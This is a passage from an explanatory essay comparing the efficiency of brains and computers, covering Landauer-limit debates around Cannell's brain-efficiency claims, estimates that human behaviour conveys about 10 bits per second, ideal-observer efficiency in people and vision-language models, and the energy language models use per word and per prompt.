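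Carlsmith gives more weight to the evidence about what brains are made of. A reversible computer must lose almost no energy at each step, but the brain is warm, boosts its signals to overcome noise and relies on diffusion, which always increases entropy. One spike in the cortex releases at least 10^10 kT. Even one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, releases about 25 kT, or 36 times the Landauer limit. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much computing as one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 of them a second, so on that assumption 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's computation.

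Carlsmith concludes that a computer is very unlikely to need more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, but he doesn't consider the method conclusive. He points out that the arguments he finds most persuasive hardly use Landauer's principle. Those arguments concern ATP and diffusion, which give no special reason to choose kT ln 2 as the energy per FLOP.

### Cannell's practical limit

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI hardware, argues that kT ln 2 is also the wrong standard for judging efficiency. A useful computer has to switch reliably, store data and send signals along wires. Cannell calculates that meeting these requirements would take 1 to 2 watts in a computer like the brain, even if it were as good as conventional hardware can get. The brain would then be within about a factor of ten of the practical limit. Cannell infers that once computers match the brain's energy efficiency, they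 will have little room to improve it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, estimates that the brain is half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. Cannell's estimate uses a practical limit instead, but Yudkowsky rejects Cannell's reasons for preferring it.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel found Cannell's analysis impressive but could not judge whether it was right. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), he offered money to anyone who would examine it, and Cannell offered to match the sum. The prize was for advancing the technical debate, whichever side an entry supported. The entrants concentrated on reliability and wires.

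**Reliable switching.** A bit is reliable only if an energy barrier stops random heat from flipping it. If the barrier has energy E, the chance of an error is about e^(−E/kT). At the Landauer limit, where E equals kT ln 2, that chance is one half. Cannell therefore uses a barrier of about 1 electronvolt (eV), or 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, which is 54 times the Landauer limit and gives an error rate of around one in 10^16.

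The entrant DaemonicSigil disputed this in *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*, concluding that a machine can erase a bit reliably with much less energy. A machine can use a high energy barrier without dissipating the barrier's full height as heat. If it slowly raises the energy of the "1" state, the bit settles into "0" while the difference is still small, and raising the empty state further takes almost no energy. Cannell objected that such calculations give the average energy over many bits, whereas a logic circuit has to erase a particular bit at a particular time. DaemonicSigil seems to be right about the basic physics, but the saving requires slow and careful operation, so 1 eV may still be a reasonable figure for fast, simple switches. Either way, a factor of 54 is small compared with 70 million.

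**Wires.** The cost of wires matters more to Cannell's conclusion. He models a wire as a chain of segments about a nanometre long, each of which must pass the bit on reliably at a cost of about 1 eV. That gives 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre, or 100 femtojoules (10^-15 joules) per millimetre, and perhaps a tenth of that with elaborate error correction. The wires on real chips do use 10 to 100 femtojoules. For the brain, Cannell takes a billion metres of nerve fibre carrying an average of 10 bits a second:

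10^18 nanometres × 10 bits per second × 10^-19 joules = 1 watt.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, rejected the chain model in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. Suppose a chip takes a tenth of a nanosecond to raise the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long. The signal travels so fast that the voltage rises along the whole wire together. No segment copies a bit from its neighbour, so the wire doesn't use energy to erase a bit at each nanometre. The chip loses the energy of charging the wire, ½CV², where C is the wire's capacitance and V the voltage. Cutting the voltage to a tenth would cut the loss to a hundredth, as long as the receiver could still detect the signal.

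Ege Erdil proposed testing Cannell's model by finding a real cable that loses less energy than the model allows. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reproduces the winning calculation, for a thick coaxial cable 100 metres long. If 1 watt of signal enters the cable, 0.094 watts reach the other end, and the cable could carry about 160 billion bits a second. The loss is about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, about 1/200 of Cannell's lower figure of 10.

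Cannell replied that such cables are enormous compared with the wires in brains and chips, and that at that width one might as well send light. This is a fair engineering point, but it means that the energy used per nanometre depends on the wire's width and how it is driven. The match with real chips therefore shows how much energy wires use at today's voltages, but doesn't show that they couldn't use less.

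Cannell seems to be right that communication dominates the brain's energy use. Levy and Calvert (2021) estimate that neurons in the human cortex use 0.1 watts to compute, by combining their inputs, and 3.5 watts to communicate, by sending spikes and releasing transmitter chemicals. If the cortex handles 10^14 synaptic events a second, computing uses 10^-15 joules per event, about 340,000 times the Landauer limit instead of 70 million. Levy and Calvert's own multiple of 10^8 is higher because it leaves out each neuron's thousands of inputs.

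Their audit supports Cannell's view that anyone designing an efficient brain should worry mainly about wiring. It doesn't establish how much of the 3.5 watts a better design could save.

### Ions or photons

Cannell also estimates the least energy a synapse needs. He treats a synaptic event as something like an 8-bit multiplication in which a flow of charged particles represents the number. Random variation makes the flow imprecise, and halving the relative error takes four times as many particles, so b bits of precision take about 2^(2b) particles. Eight bits take about 65,000, which Cannell rounds to 100,000. At roughly 0.1 eV each, that comes to about 10^-15 joules per event, or 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain. An estimated 100,000 or so ions also cross the membrane in a typical event, and Cannell takes this match as support for his estimate.

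Yudkowsky objects that a well-designed computer wouldn't send signals the way neurons do. To pass on one spike, a neuron releases thousands of transmitter molecules and lets thousands of ions through its membrane, then pumps them back. Each movement releases at least the physical minimum of heat. A better machine could send one or two photons down a fibre instead. In Yudkowsky's view, showing that neurons pump ions efficiently doesn't answer the objection if pumping ions is a wasteful way to send a signal.

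He also asked why anyone should assume eight bits. If a synapse stores its strength with about 5 bits, as some estimates suggest, it would need only about 1,000 particles, a hundredth of Cannell's figure. Cannell argues for the higher number because learning has to add up many small, noisy changes, so a synapse must store its strength more finely than a single signal requires. Artificial networks behave this way, but nobody has shown that synapses must.

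Cannell answers that a photon with an energy of 1 eV has a wavelength of about a micrometre, much larger than the smallest synapses. Optical parts therefore wouldn't fit in a brain-sized machine with as many connections as the brain, and light is better only over longer distances. This supports the view that the brain is a good design for its size and materials, but the brain is still just as far from the absolute limit.

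Riedel also doubts that the brain is anywhere near the Landauer limit. The nerves that signal a leg to kick use far more energy than the limit requires for the few bits needed to specify the movement. In other cases, Riedel says, cells may use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. Engineers can build special devices that approach the limit, but no useful, large-scale computer comes close. Riedel considers building one an extraordinarily hard problem, and thinks evolution probably hasn't solved it for the brain either.

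Some machinery inside cells operates close to the Landauer limit. Carlsmith cites a study finding that building proteins from genetic instructions uses only about ten times that much energy per step. Cannell makes a similar point about copying DNA and argues that neurons should be efficient too. The inference is weak, because molecules that copy DNA work on parts they are touching, whereas neurons have to send signals over millimetres or more.

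A commenter on the prize announcement argued instead that even if all of Cannell's figures were right, they would give the least energy needed to reproduce the brain synapse by synapse. A system that reached the same conclusions with fewer synapses, or none, could use less.

The contest drew more than 100 comments, and DaemonicSigil, Byrnes, Erdil and spxtr won $150 each. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk promoting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical and now thinks the wire model is probably invalid. He still finds many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. He judged the contest as a layman, so the awards don't settle the physics. The coaxial cable calculation is better evidence because anyone can check it.

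### Scoring intelligence in bits per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi's learning score, bits of stored structure per joule, can be calculated without knowing what a synapse computes. They pair it with a control score, bits of empowerment per joule. Empowerment measures how many different outcomes a system can reliably bring about. A robot arm that can reach any of eight positions has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If a move uses 6 joules on average, the arm scores 0.5 bits per joule.

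The Landauer limit caps the learning score at 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule at room temperature, provided that the system keeps reusing its memory and the score includes the energy used to clear it. In most real settings nobody can measure the stored structure directly, so Takahashi and Hayashi suggest measuring how well the system compresses data instead.

One worked example compares two small language models from the Pythia family, trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The model with 410 million parameters predicts a test text well enough to encode it in 3.44 bits per token, and the model with 1 billion parameters does so in 2.98. Across a billion tokens, the larger model saves about 4.5 × 10^8 bits. Training it took an estimated 4.4 × 10^9 joules more, so it saves about 0.1 bits per extra joule.

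That is about 10^21 times below the maximum, but the size of the gap depends on the length of the test text, which is arbitrary. A longer text increases the bits saved, so a trillion tokens would have given 100 bits per joule for the same two models and training. Takahashi and Hayashi recommend such scores for comparing systems on the same test, and treat the Landauer figure as a distant reference point. They also ask for bits per second alongside bits per joule, because a process can approach zero heat only by becoming extremely slow.

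### Which limit to divide by

The brain's efficiency as a percentage of "the limit" depends almost entirely on which limit is used.

| What counts as 100% | The brain's efficiency |
|---|---|
| One bit erasure per synaptic event, at the Landauer limit | 0.0000015% |
| Yudkowsky's estimate of the thermodynamic limit | 0.0002% |
| An 8-bit digital multiplication (512 erasures) per event, at the Landauer limit | 0.0008% |
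| Cannell's minimum for wires and synapses | 5 to 10% |

The Landauer limit is the same for brains, chips and anything else at the same temperature, which makes it useful for ruling out claims such as that a 20-watt brain erases 10^25 bits a second. It is much less useful for measuring efficiency, because brains and chips both score near zero, and which ranks higher depends on how many erasures one assumes per operation. Other absolute limits are even less informative. Carlsmith mentions a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations a second, but the memory of such a computer would resemble a thermonuclear explosion.

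A percentage of a practical limit can be more informative because it shows how much improvement is possible. Anyone calculating that limit has to specify the materials, size, speed and error rate, since each affects the result. For example, Cannell estimates that running the brain's circuits at a million cycles a second instead of a thousand would increase the power they need a thousandfold, to about 10,000 watts.

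Carlsmith took a rough practical limit for conventional chips from a chart based on the industry's 2015 forecasts, which suggested that energy per erasure would level off at between 1,000 and 100,000 times the Landauer limit. Chips now at about 110,000 times the Landauer limit would have roughly 1% of the best achievable efficiency if the floor is 1,000 times, and close to 100% if it is 100,000 times. There is no comparable figure for the brain. Cannell's estimate of 5 to 10% is the right kind of percentage, but more than half of the minimum power behind it comes from a model of wires that doesn't fit a real cable.

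## Information rates and the ideal observer

Information theory sets a limit on how much information a person, nerve or machine can pass on each second. This limit is more relevant to behaviour than the minimum heat released by erasing a bit. The best-known result that uses it seems to show that people act on only a hundred-millionth of the information their senses could deliver.

### Bits and channel capacity

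A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers can pick out one item from 2^20, or about a million, which is why a good player can win the game Twenty Questions. If one answer is more likely than the other, as when the question is whether a neuron that seldom fires has just fired, the answer conveys less than a bit on average. For any number of possible messages, the average information per message, or entropy, is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each message.

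A channel is anything that carries messages, and its capacity is the most information per second it can deliver reliably. Suppose a patient answers questions by pressing a switch twice a second, and the switch registers the wrong answer one time in ten. Each press leaves the listener with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about what the patient meant, so it delivers at most 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The switch therefore has a capacity of about 1.1 bits per second. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, defined capacity this way for any channel. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* sets out the definition, in which the information rate is the initial uncertainty minus the remaining uncertainty, divided by the time taken, and capacity is the highest value this rate can reach.

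Psychologists soon began to treat people as channels. When asked to identify items picked at random from a known set, volunteers averaged about 2.5 bits per judgement, equivalent to telling six items apart without error. In *Efficient human-machine control with asymmetric marginal reliability input devices*, volunteers who made selections through an unreliable input device achieved about 50 to 75% of the highest information rate that Shannon's theory allows for it. This percentage is easy to interpret because both rates are for the same device and task.

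### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements from nearly a century of research and concluded that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second. For an expert typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, the calculation is

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

The last factor comes from Shannon's 1951 study of printed English. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.8 bits, but English carries less because readers can often guess the next letter. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Most typists are also far from expert. The average in a study of 168,000 volunteers was 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second (New York Times, 2024).

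The calculation counts only differences that matter to the task. A typist who hits a key slightly harder, or a thousandth of a second later, produces the same text. Zheng and Meister therefore take the entropy of a person's possible actions and subtract the entropy that remains once the task and the person's earlier actions are known. For a typist who makes no mistakes, the manuscript determines every keystroke, so nothing is subtracted.

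| Activity | How much information, in how long | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | One of up to ten lights per press | About 5 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | One of 2^65 arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 160 words a minute | 13 |
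| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | One of 2^226 orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters a second | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising drawings of objects | Usually two of 1,000 objects in half a second | 30 to 50 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | Syllables per second × bits per syllable | 39 |

The figure for speech, 39 bits per second, comes from a 2019 study by Christophe Coupé and colleagues. Speakers of some languages produce many more syllables per second than speakers of others, but each of their syllables carries less information, so the information rates are about equal. The figure is three times the 13 bits per second for listening to English, mainly because the two estimates account for predictability differently. Coupé and colleagues measured how well one syllable predicts the next, which leaves out the help a listener gets from the rest of the sentence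 and the topic. Zheng and Meister think the true rate is lower for this reason.

Their figure of about 7 bits per second for expert play in the video game Tetris contains a calculation error. A piece can land in up to 36 ways, so each placement carries at most 5.2 bits. The best players place three or four pieces a second, so the rate should be 16 to 21 bits per second. They seem to have taken the logarithm of 36 × 3.5 instead of multiplying 3.5 by the logarithm of 36. The corrected figure is still an upper limit, because good players don't choose all 36 placements equally often.

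"About 10" therefore covers a range of roughly 5 to 50. Hand movements fall within that range too. According to *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, the psychologist Paul Fitts expressed the difficulty of reaching a target in bits and divided it by the time the movement took. In the version now used for computer pointers, a target one centimetre wide and 15 centimetres away has a difficulty of log₂(15/1 + 1) = 4 bits, so someone who reaches it in 0.8 seconds has a rate of 5 bits per second. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for people using a mouse and 0.3 to 0.5 with a brain-computer interface.

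### A hundred-millionth of what

Zheng and Meister calculate the sensory rate from the cones, the cells in the eye that detect light in daytime. A cone's voltage varies over about 100 millivolts, with random noise of about 1 millivolt, and can change about 20 times a second. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives each cone a capacity of 20 × log₂(100²), or about 270 bits per second. The 6 million cones in one eye could therefore transmit 1.6 billion bits per second. Rounding this to 10^9 and dividing by 10 gives a ratio of 10^8, which they call the sifting number.

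The ratio compares a capacity with an achieved rate. A cone reaches its capacity only if the light on it changes rapidly and unpredictably, and 6 million cones reach their combined capacity only if each also receives a different signal. The light reaching a typist's eyes from a page of handwriting is far from meeting either condition, because most of it is steady and neighbouring cones receive nearly the same signal.

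The ratio also depends on where along the visual pathway one measures. About a million nerve fibres leave the eye, and at 50 spikes a second each and 2 bits per spike, they could carry 100 million bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a lower estimate of about 10 million bits per second, scaled up from recordings of guinea-pig eyes.

| What counts as 100% | Bits per second | Share that a typist's 10 bits make up |
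|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the cones in one eye | 1.6 × 10^9 | 0.0000006% |
| Capacity of the nerve that leaves the eye | 10^8 | 0.00001% |
| The same nerve, scaled up from recordings | 10^7 | 0.0001% |
| An expert typist's rate | 10 | 100% |

Only the last row uses a maximum that a typist could reach. The average typist, at 51 words a minute, reaches 43% of it.

None of the other percentages measures unused ability, because discarding input is part of the task. AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, takes in a picture of 1.2 million bits and assigns it to one of 1,000 categories, which is 10 bits. Its output is 0.0008% of its input, but this isn't the share of its capacity that it uses. Its task is to reduce the picture to a category, so passing on more of the picture would mean doing less of the task. Likewise, a typist who reported the state of every cone cell in their eyes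 would transmit a billion bits per second without producing the manuscript.

Zheng and Meister ask why the parts of the brain that make decisions need so many neurons when they handle so little information, though they don't claim that people waste their capacity. The prefrontal cortex, which helps to plan and choose actions, has about a billion neurons, enough for 5,000 fruit flies. But a simulation with 2,000 neurons can reproduce many results from decision experiments on monkeys. In Scientific American, Meister also asks why people can't run 1,000 trains of thought in parallel, each at 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister suggest that the brain may need the neurons to switch between tasks. Making a cup of tea, for example, involves 45 brief subtasks, each drawing on different information from the senses.

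A simpler reason not to expect the number of neurons to match the number of bits is that a short answer can take a great deal of work, as it does in factoring. Choosing one of 30 legal moves in a chess position conveys 4.9 bits. A player who takes three minutes to choose conveys 0.03 bits per second, whether the player is a beginner or the world champion. Someone who spends a year finding out whether a conjecture is true conveys one bit with the answer.

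### What the critics say the figure leaves out

In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister argues that slow fingers are not holding back fast thoughts, because information enters the mind at about the same rate when no movement is needed. The Rubik's cube record supports this, since its holder spent 5.5 seconds inspecting the cube, almost as long as the 7 seconds or so spent turning it. Having to remember the cube might have slowed the inspection, but players who memorise cards take in information slightly faster, even though they have to retain it for minutes.

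Zheng and Meister think many people are under an illusion when they feel that they see far more than 10 bits' worth of detail at a glance. Vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, and people don't notice because they can look directly at anything they wonder about. Zheng and Meister also consider an artist who draws whole cities after a single helicopter ride. Even if the artist had correctly placed 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, that would require only 10,000 bits over a 45-minute flight, or about 4 bits per second. A 1970 study reported that a woman memorised patterns of 10,000 random dots in two minutes each, which would need nearly 100 bits per second, but no later study has confirmed it.

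Movement is a more serious problem for the figure. In a published comment summarised by Xie and Alanwar, the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argue that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of the body. They say that controlling movement occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system and accounts for most of the information a person handles. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But he found the case for a low rate in conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

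Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the question, estimates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second (14 × log₂ 10 × 10), assuming that 14 groups of joints can each take 10 positions and all can change 10 times a second. This is an upper limit for such a description because it treats all postures as equally likely and every joint as independent. In practice, a knee can't jump from straight to fully bent in a tenth of a second, and a walking person's legs move in a predictable pattern.

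In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, Jiang (2026) defends the low figure by separating choices from their execution. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides a few times a second which face to turn. Practised routines, reflexes, the sense of touch and the mechanism of the cube then convert each decision into a precise movement of many muscles. By Zheng and Meister's definition, the movement adds no information, because any successful way of turning the face has the same result.

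This works for the cube but less well for a person who stumbles. There the corrections decide whether the person falls, so a definition based on the task ought to count them. Nobody seems to have measured how many bits that would add. Zheng and Meister roughly estimated a rate for flies from another team's recordings of how strongly tethered flies turned when the scene around them rotated. The result was 0.62 bits per second, about a hundredth of what a single neuron in a fly's visual system conveys about the same kind of motion. This suggests that controlling movement can have a low rate too, although a fly in free flight has to steer in more than one direction.

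The estimate of 10 bits per second therefore seems about right for deliberate tasks but probably too low as a total for everything a person does. Jiang adds that all the measurements come from behaviour, so they can't rule out faster thought that never shows up in behaviour.

### The same calculation for a language model

A language model that writes 300 words in ten seconds produces 150 bits per second, using the typist's figures of five characters per word and one bit per character. This is 15 times the expert typist's rate. A data centre that serves thousands of users at once produces hundreds of thousands of bits per second.

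These numbers measure how fast text appears. A program that printed random letters and spaces at the same speed would score about 710 bits per second, because nobody could predict any of the characters. A long-winded answer also scores higher than a short one that says the same thing.

The amount of information in a message depends on what the receiver expects, as Lynn, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2019) point out in *Human information processing in complex networks*. They had people press keys to match a sequence of patterns on a screen. Each extra bit of surprise in the sequence slowed the response by 32 milliseconds, but people also responded more slowly to some patterns than to others that were equally probable, because their expectations were inaccurate.

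A better predictor lowers the score in the same way. The larger of the two Pythia models that Takahashi and Hayashi compared needs 2.98 bits per token. At about four characters per token, that is 0.75 bits per character instead of Shannon's 1, which would reduce the expert typist's rate from 10 to 7.5 bits per second without any change in the typing. Developers can also set a model to always write the most probable token. Anyone with a copy of the model and the prompt could then predict the whole answer, so the answer would contain no information for that reader.

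The typist's manuscript determines which characters are correct, but a question to a chatbot usually has many acceptable answers in many wordings. One way to avoid this problem is to ask a question with four equally likely options and count only the information in the model's choice. A model that guesses at random delivers 0 bits, however fast it writes. One that always chooses correctly delivers 2 bits per question, whether it writes one word or 3,000 words of reasoning first. If it takes ten seconds per question, its rate is 0.2 bits per second, far below the typist's.

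Machines also don't need to communicate at a human pace. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice assistants, after establishing that both were AI, stopped speaking English and exchanged data in modem-like tones. The demonstration shows that the speed of speech suits human listeners, but a faster signal between two machines isn't evidence that either thinks better.

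### Efficiency relative to an ideal observer

Counting correct choices gives a percentage with a much better denominator, the score of an ideal observer. An ideal observer is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that uses all the information available in a stimulus. No person or machine can do better on the same evidence, so its score is the maximum possible.

Suppose a screen shows scattered dots, and a person has to say whether a computer has added extra ones to the central area. The number of dots varies at random, so an area without extras sometimes has more dots than one with them. Signal detection theory, the standard account of such judgements, treats the person's impression as a number that follows a bell curve across trials, with a higher average when the extras are present. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation,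 a measure of the curve's spread, so a person with a d′ of zero is guessing.

Researchers work out d′ from the answers:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. Someone who reports extra dots on 69% of the screens that have them and on 31% of those that don't has a d′ of 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0.

The ideal observer counts the dots. If the central area contains 100 on average, chance makes the count vary with a standard deviation of √100, or 10. If the computer adds 14 dots, the ideal d′ is 14/10 = 1.4. The person's efficiency is then

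(d′ of the person ÷ d′ of the ideal observer)² = (1.0 ÷ 1.4)² = 51%.

Squaring the ratio gives the share of the evidence that an ideal observer would need to match the person. An ideal observer that saw only half of the dots would expect 50 and look for 7 extras, so its d′ would be 7/√50, or 0.99, about the same as the person's. The gap looks much smaller in accuracy, since a d′ of 1.0 corresponds to 69% correct answers and a d′ of 1.4 to 76%.

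These counts are invented, but the design follows Horace Barlow, a British neuroscientist who measured this kind of efficiency in *The efficiency of detecting changes of density in random dot patterns* (1978). Barlow used a computer to scatter dots at random and raise their average density in a target area, then compared people's d′ with that of an observer who counted perfectly. At best, people were about 50% efficient. When Barlow and Reeves (1979) asked people to detect mirror symmetry in dot patterns, efficiency was about 25%.

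An efficiency of 50% means that half of the evidence on the screen had no effect on the answer, not that people used half of their brains or effort. This may be because people judged the number of dots imprecisely or included some from outside the target area.

Because the ideal observer sets an exact maximum, researchers can use low human efficiency to study how perception works. Denis Pelli, Bart Farell and Deborah Moore showed in *The remarkable inefficiency of word recognition* (2003) that efficiency at identifying faint words is inversely proportional to their length, so readers are a fifth as efficient with a five-letter word as with a single letter. Efficiency would not fall with length if readers recognised words as whole shapes, so the result suggests that they have to detect the letters separately, even in very familiar words.

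### Testing machines against the same standard

Xie and Alanwar applied an ideal observer to six vision-language models, programs that take in both pictures and text. Each model had to estimate the position of a marker on a ruled line from a picture, which the researchers blurred to different degrees, and a sentence that gave the position as a range, such as between two numbers on the line. In the key trials, the picture and the sentence disagreed slightly, so the researchers could infer from the answer how much weight the model gave to each.

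An ideal observer weights each source by its reliability, which is one divided by the square of its typical error. If a picture is typically off by 1 unit and a sentence by 2, their reliabilities are 1 and 0.25, so the picture should get 80% of the weight. If blurring raises the picture's error to 2, its weight should fall to 50%. Xie and Alanwar measured how far the weights of six models moved when the ideal weights moved. The weights of the best model, Qwen3-VL-32B, moved 82% as far, which in this example would lower the picture's weight by about 25 points instead of 30. Those of the worst, Phi-4-multimodal, moved 11% as far, or about 3 points.

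Between 39 and 78% of the models' answers just gave the middle of the range in the sentence. When both sources are equally reliable, copying the sentence produces twice the average squared error of the ideal combination, which is an efficiency of 50%. People do better on a comparable problem. In an experiment that Xie and Alanwar cite, volunteers judging an object by sight and touch weighted the two senses almost as an ideal observer would. The results for the six models may not apply to the leading ones, which are much larger.

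The 11 to 82% also measures something different from Barlow's 50%. Barlow's ideal observer saw every dot perfectly, while Xie and Alanwar gave theirs each model's own errors in reading the picture. Their score therefore measures how well a model combines what it has read, without penalising it for reading badly. The score also depends on how the ideal observer interprets the sentence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 69% if the observer treats every position in the stated range as equally likely, and 99% if it treats the middle as more likely than the ends.

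### Where no ideal observer exists

Barlow could calculate an ideal because the computer generated the dots from known probabilities, only two answers were possible, and one of them was correct. An ideal is harder to calculate for even slightly richer tasks. Xie and Alanwar also showed their models photographs of objects in the wrong colour, such as a purple banana, to see how much the word "banana" shifted the answer towards yellow. They tried to calculate the best possible answer from each model's expectations and its reading of the image, but the calculation failed their checks, so they reported no comparison with an ideal.

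Chess has a perfect strategy in principle, since in every position some move leads to the best result a player can force. But nobody can calculate it for most positions, because there are far too many possible games. Researchers can rate players against each other or against the best available program, but a player's score as a percentage of that program's would fall as soon as a better program appeared.

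There is no perfect answer to calculate for writing an essay or advising a friend. Nobody can list all the possible essays, state how likely each is to be the right one, or say how much worse the second-best is than the best. Judges can still compare a person's essay with a machine's, but they can't give either an efficiency score such as 51%.

An ideal observer also has unlimited time, energy and memory. A few lines of code that count dots would score 100% in Barlow's experiment, twice a person's score, but couldn't do anything else. The score measures how much of the evidence on the screen the program uses, not how much energy it needs for each answer.

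## Energy per completed task

The most direct way to compare the energy efficiency of people and machines is to fix a task and a standard of quality, then divide the energy each uses by the number of tasks it completes. Altman had this comparison in mind when he spoke of the energy it takes to answer one question. The comparison still requires deciding which energy to count.

### Joules per word

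Olin-Ammentorp compared the energy that people and language models use per word. People talk at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules in the 0.3 seconds each word takes. The figure ranges from 12 joules for a slow talker at 100 words a minute to 4 joules for a fast one at 300. Olin-Ammentorp took published measurements of 12 language models on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips and assumed two tokens per word. English usually takes only about 1.3, so this assumption overstates the models' energy use per word. Even so, the models as a group used clearly less energy per word than people.

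Talking takes a person little energy per word, though, and a chatbot's answer is often closer to an essay than to small talk. In *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) assume that authors typically write 300 words an hour, Mark Twain's reported output. At that rate, each word takes 12 seconds, during which the brain alone uses 240 joules.

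| Energy counted | Talking, 200 words a minute | Composing, 300 words an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Only what thinking adds (about 1 watt) | 0.3 J per word | 12 J per word |
| The whole brain (20 watts) | 6 J | 240 J |
| The whole body (100 watts) | 30 J | 1,200 J |

The largest figure is 4,000 times the smallest. If a 300-word chatbot answer uses 0.34 Wh, Altman's figure, that is 4 joules per word. The only lower figure in the table is the 0.3 joules that talking adds.

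### How sharing a model lowers its energy per word

The low figures for machines depend on batching, which means processing many users' requests together so that each read of the model's parameters from memory serves all of them.

Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as

E(b) = (mb + k)/b,

where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy of reading the parameters once, and m is the energy of the extra work for each request. In one step the chip uses k joules for the reading and m joules for each of the b requests, and it produces b tokens. Each token therefore takes m + k/b joules. As the batch grows, k/b shrinks towards zero and the energy per token falls towards m.

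Suppose that k is 20 joules and m is 1 joule.

| Requests in the batch | Energy per token | Energy per word, at two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 J | 42 J |
| 10 | 3 J | 6 J |
| 100 | 1.2 J | 2.4 J |
| 1,000 | 1.02 J | 2.04 J |

With these invented numbers, the model needs ten simultaneous users to match a person talking. Going from 100 users to 1,000 saves very little.

Real models show a similar increase in energy per token when a machine handles only one request at a time. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) compared seven model setups on a machine with eight H100 chips, both fully loaded and with a single request at a time. With one request, each token took 6.6 times as much energy on average, and 18.5 times in the worst case, because the machine generated tokens at about an eleventh of its fully loaded speed while its power fell by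 only a third.

A token took 9.8 joules in the model with the fewest active parameters and 33 joules in the one with the most. At two tokens per word, that is 20 to 66 joules per word, or three to eleven times what the brain uses while a person talks. Batching doesn't always make the machine more efficient than the brain. Qwen3-235B, a large model, used roughly 3 joules per token on a fully loaded machine, or about 6 joules per word, the same as the brain during speech.

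The single-request figures probably overstate the energy a well-chosen home computer would use, because eight chips are a poor choice for one user. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, found that moving a smaller model from one H100 to eight cut the time per task by 22% but used 3.24 times the energy.

Providers can't enlarge batches forever, because each user in a bigger batch waits longer for the next token. The chip must also keep working data for every conversation in memory, and that data grows with each token, so fewer long conversations fit at once. When Yang and Armour let models write very long answers, the number of answers in progress fell to 19 to 37% of its initial level, while the chips' power stayed at 78 to 94%. Tokens near the end of an answer took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as those near the start.

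The formula also fits a person, except that b is always 1. Of the 6 joules per spoken word, about 5.7 keep the brain running and the task adds the other 0.3. The 5.7 joules can't be divided among a hundred separate conversations, because nobody can hold that many at once. The 0.3 joules corresponds to m, the energy that one more request adds to a chip that is already running.

### Energy per prompt

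Companies that disclose their energy use usually report it per query. Of the sources Bahi reviewed, only Google, OpenAI and the French company Mistral published figures per query, and Mistral's cover emissions and water instead of energy. Google measured its figure of 0.24 Wh, while OpenAI has not explained how it arrived at 0.34 Wh.

These two figures are still credible because other estimates for similar services are close to them. Bahi collected 33 estimates for a short chat answer, adjusted them to a common accounting boundary, and found a hundredfold spread, from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh. The lowest is for a small open model, and the highest dates from 2023. But the five estimates for the standard version of ChatGPT or Gemini, or for a typical large service, range only from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh. Google reported that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, so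 such figures soon go out of date.

Google's full figure is 1.7 times the energy of its AI chips alone, but the overhead varies between data centres. *LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* (2026) reports that an average data centre draws 1.56 watts for every watt that reaches its computers, and the best draw about 1.08.

The boundary can even change which machine looks better. Yang and Armour compared a small desktop computer, Nvidia's GB10, with a workstation card. Counting only the graphics processor, the GB10 used 39% less energy for the same work. Counting its whole chip package, including the main memory, it used 3% more. (The workstation card's figure already included the card's own memory.)

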